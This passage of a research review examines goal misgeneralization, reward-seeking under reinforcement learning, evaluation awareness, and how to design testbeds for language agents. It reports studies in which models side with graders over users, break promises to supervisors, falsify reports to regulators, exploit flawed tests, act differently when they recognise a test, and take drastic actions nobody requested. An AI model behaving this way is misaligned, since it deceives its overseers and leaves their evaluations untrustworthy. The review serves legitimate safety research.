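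The best models therefore no longer show the poor exploration that Arghal and colleagues saw in GPT-5.1. The large gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 scores also shows that the software around a model can determine whether it looks competent. As these capability failures become rarer, a strong agent's detours in a maze become better evidence about its goals, and experiments with hidden squares become more practical.

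### Generated tasks for training

Developers also train language models on generated tasks. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 generators for problems in areas such as algebra, logic, graphs and games. Each comes with a program that checks answers, so developers can train a model by reinforcement learning without a person judging its work. Settings control a problem's difficulty, structure, and superficial features such as names and wording.

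On the hard settings, the best model tested in 2025, o3-mini, scored 63.5%. The strongest models scored below 50% on games and other tasks that describe spatial layouts in text. These scores predate the models that now do well on ARC-AGI-3.

Training on one kind of task can also improve performance on others. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on algorithmic problems, its score rose from 23.8% to 52.9% in algebra and from 0.8% to 23.2% in geometry. Training on games raised its algebra score to 45.6%, but in a separate experiment it raised the score on an unseen game only from 0% to 3.3%. Some of these gains may come from learning the answer format, which the training also rewarded. On MATH, an established test outside the collection, training on generated mathematics problems raised the same model's score from 48.5% to 58.2%.

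Later collections extend the approach. *TRON* (2026) adds 520 environments that present problems as images. *Reasoning Core* (2026) studies the use of generated problems as examples for a model to imitate, though its checkers can also supply rewards.

These experiments measure skill, but the same generators could be used to study goals. An experimenter could train a model on logic puzzles whose correct answer is always the first name mentioned, then vary the answer's position at test. As in CoinRun, the reward would be correct, but the model could earn full reward in training by always giving the first name. Mixing in many other kinds of puzzle would make that shortcut less useful, though it might favor reward-seeking instead.

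## Whether the findings hold for the training of language models

In 2022, Shah and colleagues included a language model among their examples of goal misgeneralization. They gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks the user for the value of each unknown in an expression such as $x + y - 3$ and then gives the answer. All ten expressions had exactly two unknowns. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, as in $6 + 2$, it generated redundant questions such as "What's 6?" before giving the answer.

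The ten dialogues fit both "ask for whatever is missing" and "always ask something first", much as CoinRun's training levels fit two goals. But the dialogues were in Gopher's prompt, so they didn't change its weights, and it received no reward. The result shows that a language model can pick up the wrong goal from ambiguous examples in its prompt. It is much weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, which is how the CoinRun agent got its goal.

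### Ambiguity and chance

Developers now train language models heavily with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* studied a task where models had to find a rule that explains some examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The checker was ambiguous because it tested only whether an answer gave the right directions, so it accepted a list of each train's direction as well as a rule. After RLVR, the models systematically stopped looking for rules and gave such lists instead.

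By the simple test that Langosco and colleagues proposed, this is reward misspecification, because the models scored well on the reward that trained them. The remedy would still be similar to moving the coin in CoinRun. Researchers would check each answer on trains that the model hasn't seen, where an answer that only lists trains is useless.

Chance also matters in language models. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a model with 2 billion parameters 60 times, letting it reward its own answers from 0 to 9. The runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they produced very different models. Some claimed to have human-like feelings, one kind became a party loyalist, and another awarded itself full marks in the text of its answers. Zhong calls this a toy project, and a self-chosen reward leaves far more outcomes open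 than a maze with a yellow line does. Still, the result agrees with what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found in their 100 maze agents: when the reward doesn't determine the outcome, a single training run can't show what is typical.

### Old goals and mixed goals

The maze agents that Brown and Young trained kept preferring features of their first goal long after those features had stopped earning reward. The evidence for this in language models is more limited. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) saw something similar when they tried to train versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please one particular party. Early versions often went back to putting OpenAI's policies above users' requests.

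*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured a different trait, how often a model mentions that it may be in a test, at every stage of training. Olmo 3 is useful for this because its developers published checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from different points in training. The rate was about 1% in pretraining and rose substantially when the model learned to imitate example answers. It collapsed when the model trained on preferences between answers, then rose again during RLVR. So a later stage can remove a habit, at least from what the model writes. The habit may have survived unexpressed until RLVR, or RLVR may have produced it afresh.

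Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* gives a reason to expect early tendencies to persist, which it calls rich-get-richer dynamics. A tendency that is already common when reinforcement learning begins gets more practice and more chances to earn reward, so a small lead can grow. In the maze result, by contrast, the old preference earned no reward and persisted because no training pressure opposed it.

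Mini and colleagues' mouse went for the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. Højmark and colleagues expect language models' behavior to vary in a similar way. In ordinary chat, a model might rely on what usually satisfies users, but it might think about graders in tasks that resemble its training. They therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular set of tasks.

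### Changing beliefs instead of levels

Moving the coin can reveal that a CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal. A language model that does whatever its grader rewards is harder to detect, because it behaves like a well-intentioned model whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore kept the tasks the same and changed what the model believed about the grader. They define reward-seeking as how strongly those beliefs affect behavior. The grader can be part of training, but it can also be a test or a monitor that watches a deployed model, as OpenAI explains in its post on the work.

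The method works like this:

1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as the model's users, prefers the opposite. They describe a second world with the preferences swapped.
2. A language model expands each description into about 9,200 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers.
3. One copy of the model under study trains on the first set of documents, and another copy trains on the second. The documents never describe how AI models respond to these preferences, so the copies can't simply imitate them.
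4. Both copies do the same tasks, and the researchers compare their behavior.

For most tests they chose matters of coding style with no right answer, such as whether to write single or double quotes. If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often a model uses style $f$ when it has learned that the grader $G$ wants $f$ and the other authority $D$ doesn't, the gap is

$$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\,R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{logit}\,R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

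where $\text{logit}\,R = \ln\frac{R}{1-R}$. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Log-odds keep the measure from saturating when a style is already very common or very rare.

The second authority is essential because in a simpler version, where the documents covered one authority at a time, models carried that authority's preference over to others. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law favored a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership must want to comply with the law, so it adopted the style. A model whose only goal is to serve users could likewise adopt a grader's preference by inferring that users share it.

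Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favored the grader and the training did move it toward users. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that changes between versions of a model are more trustworthy than the size of any single gap.

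### More reinforcement learning, more reward-seeking

They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, rose during the run. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents. The rise was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on two of the other three main tests.

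They also tested a choice that matters more than quotation marks. In one coding task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done |
|---|---|---|
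| Early o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Late o3 | 87% | 9% |

On the log-odds scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Its behavior changed because it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint became more honest with either set of documents, probably because both sets made honesty more prominent. In a second test, where the model can falsify reports to regulators, the gap was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

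Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues compared two models with versions of them that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained to exploit flaws in their tests. The average gap in the grader's favor on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model.

This is the closest counterpart so far to a distinguishing level for language models, because the two possible goals predict different behavior and the experimenters control which behavior each goal predicts. A moved coin really is in a different place, but this test works only if each copy learns the documents and recalls them during the task. A copy that doesn't will show no gap, whatever its goal, and recall was low in some of the tests.

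### A replication on Olmo 3

The o3 results come from a single run that outsiders can't inspect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, comparing checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and found no such effect.

One possible reason is the amount of reinforcement learning. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* cites a comparison of two 32-billion-parameter Olmo models trained identically except that one received about three more weeks of RLVR. Mentions of being tested were about twice as frequent in that model's output. If awareness of tests keeps growing with RLVR, sensitivity to graders might appear only after more training than the published checkpoints received.

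The training tasks may also matter. A model gains more from thinking about its grader if the grader is easy to fool. The two cheating models show how much training with such graders can strengthen reward-seeking. Olmo models can also learn to cheat. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a version of Olmo-7b that learned to exploit its rewards became one of the most misaligned models in the experiments.

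The documents may also have failed to change what Olmo believed about its grader. One could test this by training an Olmo model to please the grader and checking whether the method detects it, as Højmark and colleagues did with gpt-oss-120b.

A null result is consistent with the original paper, in which the unmodified Kimi K2.5 had an average gap of only 2 points. Together, the studies suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking but doesn't always do so.

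### How a trait spreads without earning reward

The safety organization Apollo Research wrote *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, trait selection decomposition, quantifies the training pressures behind these changes, and the researchers tested it on several training pipelines.

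A separate paper shows what this kind of accounting looks like. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the change in a trait with the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

Here $T$ is the average level of the trait, $s$ is how strongly a given answer shows it, and $\omega$ is the factor by which one training step multiplies that answer's probability. The second term accounts for changes in an answer's score. It is zero for any trait that can be judged from the text alone, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever checkpoint produced it.

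Suppose half of a model's answers follow a user's hint. If a training step makes each of these 1.2 times as likely and each of the others 0.8 times as likely, the covariance is $0.5 \times 1.2 - 0.5 = 0.1$, and the share that follows the hint rises from 50% to 60%. This can happen whenever answers that follow hints tend to receive higher rewards, even if the reward is not based on hints.

Soubki and colleagues tested this with a model of half a billion parameters that had to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions such as $(36+22) \times 6$ with a single letter. Each question had four options and came with another person's suggestion. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. They varied how often the suggestion was right in training, then measured how often a wrong suggestion changed the model's answer:

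| Suggestions correct in training | Influence of wrong suggestions after training |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | Near zero |
| 10% | Near zero |
| 25% | Near zero |
| 50% | Model follows almost all of them |
| 75% | Model follows almost all of them |
| 90% | Model follows almost all of them |

The equation's estimate of the final change was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. Because the equation is true by definition, this is stronger evidence that the sampling works than it is for a theory of training. The equation also requires the model from after each step, so it can explain past changes but can't forecast a run.

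The results in the table are more surprising. When suggestions were right half the time, half of the training questions were distinguishing, meaning that following the suggestion reduced the reward. That was not enough to make a large difference, although in CoinRun placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was.

The most likely explanation is that the model was too small to calculate most of the answers. With four options, guessing is right 25% of the time, so following suggestions improves accuracy only if they are right more often than that, which is consistent with where the change occurs. A distinguishing level can correct a model only if the model can do what the designer intended, or can learn to. For the same reason, this would probably be a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' stricter definition, though from the outside the model seems to want to agree with people.

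### Why many environments might favor reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a forum post from March 2026, uses a toy model to ask when reinforcement learning selects for thinking about reward. Its hypothesis is that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. It divides a model's attempts at a task into two kinds. In one kind, the model reasons about what the grader wants and acts on that. In the other, it just does the task. The toy model extends the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe competing types in a population:

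$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(s_R - s_L)$$

In this standard form, $p$ is the share of attempts that are reward-seeking, $s_R$ is their average reward and $s_L$ is the average reward of the rest. The post adds that both skills improve in proportion to how often the model uses them, and that the habit and the skills can carry over to similar environments.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with an advantage and the model's skill at doing the task directly improves too slowly to catch up. It can also win without a head start if the model's skill at pleasing the grader improves much faster. Otherwise, the model learns to do the task directly and any advantage from reward-seeking disappears.

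In a simplified example, training in more environments can make reward-seeking much more common. Suppose 1% of attempts are reward-seeking at first, and these earn 0.1 more than direct attempts in each environment until 20 units of training there have made the rewards equal. If all training takes place in one environment, the share of reward-seeking attempts rises to about 7% and stays there, even after 420 units. Now suppose the 420 units are spread evenly over 21 environments, and a tenth of the push toward reward-seeking in each environment carries over to each of the others. Reward-seeking then grows three times as fast in every environment, because $1 + 20 \times 0.1 = 3$, and its share reaches about 80% by the time the rewards are equal.

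This depends on training for long enough. With only 20 units of training in total, the single environment would still reach 7%, but 21 environments would reach only 1.3%, since each would get less than one unit. The example also assumes that direct skills don't carry over at all. If they carried over as well as the habit does, the gaps would close three times as fast and the share would again stop at 7%.

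The requirement was somewhat weaker in the post's own simulations, where environments differ in similarity and difficulty. Reward-seeking increased with the number of environments if it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as direct skills. Neither condition is certain to hold. One commenter thought that context-specific drives might well make the best strategies easier to find. Another pointed out that reasoning about a grader uses resources, so training should favor improving the direct skill over adding a habit that merely accompanies it. The same commenter noted that arithmetic also transfers to many tasks but is not reward-seeking.

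The post describes its assumptions as strong and unrealistic, and proposes testing them in language models built to have known skill gaps.

### Two kinds of variety

These arguments appear to conflict with the result that varied levels remove proxies. They are compatible, because the effect of variety depends on whether the proxy ever fails in training:

| Strategy | Where it loses reward | Likely effect of more varied training |
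|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner | Where the cheese is elsewhere | Corrects it, given enough such levels |
| Follow suggestions | Where the suggestion is wrong | Corrects it if the model can find the answer itself |
| Do what the grader rewards | Nowhere, if the model reads the grader correctly | Leaves it in place or strengthens it |

The regret theorems concern levels where pursuing the proxy earns less reward. A designer can build such levels for the first two strategies. In the third, however, the reward is the grader's verdict, so a model that predicts the verdict perfectly has no regret in any level. If the grader makes a mistake, pleasing it differs from doing the task, but the reward then favors pleasing the grader. Højmark and colleagues make the same point about widening the training distribution, since a reward-seeker that anticipates its grader does nothing that training would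 penalize.

Both effects can happen in one run, because each shortcut that variety removes leaves more room for strategies that work in every task.

But doing the task is also a strategy that works everywhere. If the graders are accurate, a model that does the task can earn as much reward as one that thinks about its grader, so variety favors both. Reward-seeking has an advantage where graders are wrong or easy to fool, or where the task is so vague that guessing what the grader checks helps. On this view, the number of environments alone predicts little, because adding 100 with careful graders is quite different from adding 100 with sloppy ones.

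Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several simple motivations that would do about equally well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. One reason it gives is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the reward is allowed. This removes the advantage of cheating, because a model that follows instructions can then earn the same reward as one that cheats.

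Developers could also plant false clues about the grader, such as a grading script that isn't in use. A model that acted on the clue would lose reward, so the task would be a distinguishing level for reward-seeking that trusts such clues. But a more careful reward-seeker would learn to check its clues, so the false ones might only teach the model to understand its grader better.

### What small agents don't have

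By the time a language model earns its first reward, it has been trained on text about unit tests, graders and reinforcement learning. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that this starting point matters because training can evaluate only the motivations that a model tries out. In the example with 21 environments, if reward-seeking had started at 0.01% of attempts instead of 1%, its share would have reached about 4% rather than 80%. *Physics of RL* found that adding environments can offset a lower starting share, so starting with little reward-seeking would help less in very broad training.

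Language models also receive goals in words. An XLand agent gets its goal as an input too, but nothing else in its world gives it a conflicting one. A language model can face an instruction, a company policy, a promise it has just made and a visible grading script that all conflict with one another. In one hand-picked transcript that Højmark and colleagues published, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for an odd number while a block of metadata showed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model decided to satisfy the grader. This kind of conflict can't arise in CoinRun, because the intended goal and the reward are the same by construction. When it arises in training, reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization become hard to separate.

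The third difference is knowledge of being trained or tested. A CoinRun agent doesn't infer from a coin's unusual position that it is being studied, but language models often notice when they are. When Højmark and colleagues stated a grader's preference in the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between the grader's preference and users' preferences as a test, and wrote the code that users would prefer. This is one reason they taught beliefs through documents instead. Models also don't always mention what they have noticed. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a monitor of internal activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

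An obvious response is to keep such knowledge out of the model. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, supports removing information about specific training environments and tests but is wary of removing general knowledge about how developers train and oversee models. At present, models that follow automated graders to the letter seem to do so mainly when they think one is judging them. A model that could no longer tell graders from people might start following people's instructions just as literally.

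## What properties an alignment testbed needs

A testbed for goal misgeneralization should reveal which goal an agent has learned and why it learned that one. The experiments so far suggest seven properties that help:

1. Researchers know the intended goal exactly. Otherwise they can't say whether an agent that followed a bot to the wrong spheres had failed or had imitated well.
2. A dial sets how often the goal and the proxy separate in training. The mouse in the cheese-in-the-corner maze needed a larger share of corrective levels than the CoinRun agent did.
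3. The agent's skills survive the change of levels. When experimenters flipped an agent's view upside down, it got stuck, and its failure revealed nothing about its goal.
4. There are several candidate proxies. Moving the coin ruled out "get the coin", but it took a permeable wall to separate "go right" from "go to the wall".
5. A program can compute the best possible return. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did well with the true maximum but worse than ordinary training with an estimate.
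6. Levels and training runs are cheap enough to repeat with many random seeds. One strong preference appeared in only one of 512 maze agents.
7. Researchers can examine the network. Behavior alone would not have shown that the CoinRun critic valued the end wall.

The most important properties are a precisely specified goal and agents that keep their skills in new environments, because without them researchers can't tell whether a failure is goal misgeneralization. The other properties determine how much researchers can learn about it.

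### Eight environments compared

The ratings below are rough judgments about each environment as researchers have used it. The cheese grids are the three environments that Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote in JAX, a library for fast numerical computing.

| Environment | Exact goal | Dial | Skills survive | Several proxies | Optimum | Cheap runs | Open internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
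| Procgen Maze | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Cheese grids | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Safety Gridworlds | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SafeLife | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Sokoban | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| XLand | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Text grids for language agents | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |

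The mazes and cheese grids meet these requirements best, partly because researchers adapted them for this purpose. SafeLife measures damage precisely, but there is no rule for how much damage is acceptable in exchange for finishing a task. In text grids, an experimenter can place a useless key but can't control what the model learned about keys in pretraining.

Adding a proxy would be enough to make Sokoban much more useful. A generator could put all the targets in the upper half of the board during training and move them elsewhere at test time. Researchers could then study a wrong goal in the network whose planning they understand best.

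Simplifying an environment to make it faster can also limit what agents learn from it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that their faster, simplified version of Procgen Maze may not be diverse enough for agents to learn meaningful generalizations.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose 5% of training runs produce the wrong goal. The chance that $n$ runs all miss it is $0.95^n$, so a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires

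$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

or 59 runs. Five runs would have only a 23% chance of showing the problem, and ten runs a 40% chance. On one graphics processor, 59 runs take about 39 hours in the simplified maze and 98 days in the original. For a goal that appears once in 512 runs, the same calculation gives 1,533 runs, which would take about six weeks in the simplified maze and seven years in the original.

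Seeing a wrong goal once is also much easier than measuring how common it is. If 3 of 59 agents have it, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 14%. Researchers would need about 900 runs with each method to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new training method cuts the rate from 5% to 2.5%.

Testing one agent in 10,000 levels measures that agent precisely but doesn't show how an agent trained with a different seed would behave, so more test levels don't replace more training runs. Test levels do help interpret each agent's choices. For example, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated reaching an object first in 80% of levels as a full preference.

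### Subjects that recognize a test

The eighth property is that the subject behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Testbeds for small agents have never needed this property, but language models can often recognize tests, an ability called evaluation awareness.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked where each came from. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors. The best of nine models in a 2025 study that they build on scored 0.83, though on a different set of transcripts.

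These scores depend partly on which model generated the transcripts. Li and colleagues found that this accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like real-use transcripts seemed. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use.

Evaluation awareness is also spreading. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost none to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

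A model's answers often don't show that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models. In each one, activations in the best layer separated test questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7, but at least 93.9% of the model's answers showed no sign of awareness of being tested. Test questions differ from chat messages in style as well as purpose, so the separation may partly reflect style.

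Models can become better at recognizing tests while mentioning them less often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, version 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for version 4.5, but it brought up the subject unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%.

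A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for a testbed only if it changes the model's behavior, and the evidence on that is mixed. In its report on Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic described the effects so far as modest, although the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an earlier Anthropic experiment in which suppressing this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the model more likely, in some cases, to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

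Newer models may change their behavior more when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the post's findings very tentative, and this comparison used a single task.

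Anthropic's own audits of the related Claude Mythos 5.2 support the same conclusion. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge concluded that the model's awareness of a test had shaped one of its choices, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the company said little about whether this awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

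A model's belief about what a test measures may affect its behavior more than knowing that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models all did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Stating an objective for the test changed performance substantially, and correct and incorrect objectives changed it in opposite directions. The line that peralice added also named an objective, which may be why it worked.

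This kind of guessing could ruin a test of goals. A model might ignore a useless key because it suspects a distraction, or fetch it because it thinks the test rewards thoroughness. Højmark and colleagues published a transcript in which a model decided to follow users' preferences because it expected graders to reward that. A test that recorded only the model's choice would have classified this reward-seeking model as loyal to users.

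### Whether generated tasks give themselves away

Donnelly and colleagues trained a model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the sign § to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in only 14.8% of answers to real users' messages and 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, a test made of harmful requests. The model seems to have relied more on whether a prompt looked like an exam question than on the purpose of the request. A text grid with a choice of four moves probably looks like an exam too.

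The results for agents are less clear. The sign almost never appeared in two tests with tools, but it was also rare there when agents were told in the prompt that the task was an evaluation. So its rarity doesn't show that tasks with tools are harder to recognize as evaluations.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separated the effect of the task from that of the environment. They used Petri, a tool in which one model plays the user and simulates the environment of the model under test, and added a close imitation of the coding program Claude Code. When the tasks were ordinary ones from real use, most models did no better than chance at telling the simulation from real sessions, and the best was right 62% of the time. The models still recognized scenarios that gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research, so a realistic environment does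 not hide a test when the task itself is unusual.

Generating many levels doesn't solve this by itself. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation of why it withheld full results from one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests were many similar variants of three scenarios, and in all three the model often mentioned that it was being tested. Anthropic expected that it recognized the other variants too. A maze generator has the same weakness, since a model that recognizes one maze as a test will probably recognize its other mazes too.

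Generated levels have an advantage over simulated offices because training and test levels from the same generator can look alike except for the feature under study. A language model may then detect that every level is artificial but still be unable to tell which ones reveal its goal.

Researchers can't yet rely on a model's internals to detect recognition. Donnelly and colleagues tried three families of methods for predicting the § sign from activations. The best version of each had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 across four datasets, and all three were near chance on one dataset.

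### Control against realism

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, measured what happens when testers pursue realism. Before each step of a Petri audit, their method drafts several versions, revises them using criticism from a copy of the model under test, and keeps the most realistic one. They then showed the model a finished audit and a real transcript and asked which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the audit would win half the time:

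| Model under test | Ordinary audit wins (%) | Revised audit wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 |

The revised audits followed their instructions less closely, so testers had less control over what they were testing. They lost the most control with GPT-5.5, whose criticism reflected the audit's purpose only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8.

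Realism also changed which misbehavior appeared. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. The realistic versions never created the situation that triggered this, but in them Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm buried in routine work. The two kinds of audit therefore measure somewhat different things, and neither is simply a better version of the other.

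Toy settings are useful because they support claims about causes. Brown and Young chose mazes because a theory of how training shapes goals requires experiments that vary the training systematically. If one group of agents trains on a red cross and another on a red diamond, and the groups then prefer different things, the training goal is the likely cause. An audit of a finished language model can uncover strange behavior but usually can't show which part of training produced it.

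Critics doubt that small agents share the mechanisms that matter. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, who run toy experiments themselves, also question how far findings like theirs apply beyond toy examples, since real images rarely contain pure colors. A preference that depends on the red or green channel has no obvious counterpart in a model that reads text. A maze agent can't become a reward-seeker because it has no beliefs about graders.

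Toy results that follow from the levels alone hold for a large language model as much as for a small network. For example, if two goals always coincide in training, the levels leave it ambiguous which one is intended, whatever the learner. Results that depend on the learner are much less likely to transfer, such as the share of levels with randomly placed coins needed to correct a CoinRun agent, or the preference for crosses over diamonds. Researchers could tell the two kinds apart by training small agents and language models of increasing size on the same levels.

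### A warehouse for language agents

A simulated warehouse, described in text, could meet most of these requirements. A program would generate about 20 connected rooms and put two parts in them. The agent would receive an order for a part number, walk from room to room, read the labels and deliver one part. Delivering the right part would add 1 point to its score, and each step would subtract 0.01.

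In ordinary training levels, the ordered part would also have a green label, come first in the inventory list, lie closer to the entrance and have the later arrival date. An agent could choose correctly by using any of these features and ignoring the part number. A separate setting for each feature would control how often the other part has it instead, from 0 to 10% of training levels.

During testing, the generator would assign each feature to either part independently, giving $2^4 = 16$ combinations. With 100 levels per combination, each agent would face 1,600 test levels. An agent that pursues green labels would deliver the wrong part in the eight combinations where that part has the green label. Pursuing any of the other three proxies would cause errors in a different set of eight, so the pattern of mistakes would show which feature the agent relies on.

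A search program could find the shortest route, which would let researchers calculate regret exactly. If the best route takes 12 steps, the best return is 0.88. Delivering the wrong part in 12 steps earns −0.12, a regret of 1, while delivering the right part in 20 steps earns 0.80, a regret of 0.08. Regret therefore distinguishes a wrong choice from slow navigation. To check the model's skills, researchers would test it on new layouts where all four features still belong to the ordered part, and would separately ask it to match part numbers to orders.

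The model under test would be an open-weight model small enough to train with at least 59 seeds per setting. If one run took three hours on one GPU, 59 runs would take about a week. All the runs would start from the same pretrained model, so researchers should repeat some of them with other models. Saved checkpoints and pairs of levels that differ in a single feature would help them look for the proxy inside the network.

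The model would probably notice that the warehouse is artificial. Researchers should therefore measure whether it can tell test levels from training levels, and aim for an AUROC near 0.5. They should also run each test level three times, once with no comment, once with a true statement of what the test measures, and once with a false one. If these statements change which part the model delivers, its choices without them are weak evidence about its goal. Generating some levels as libraries or pharmacies would make the tests less repetitive.

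The warehouse would still not separate the intended goal from one proxy, getting approval from the program that checks deliveries. Researchers could test for this proxy with contrasting documents about the checker's preferences, as Højmark and colleagues did for graders.
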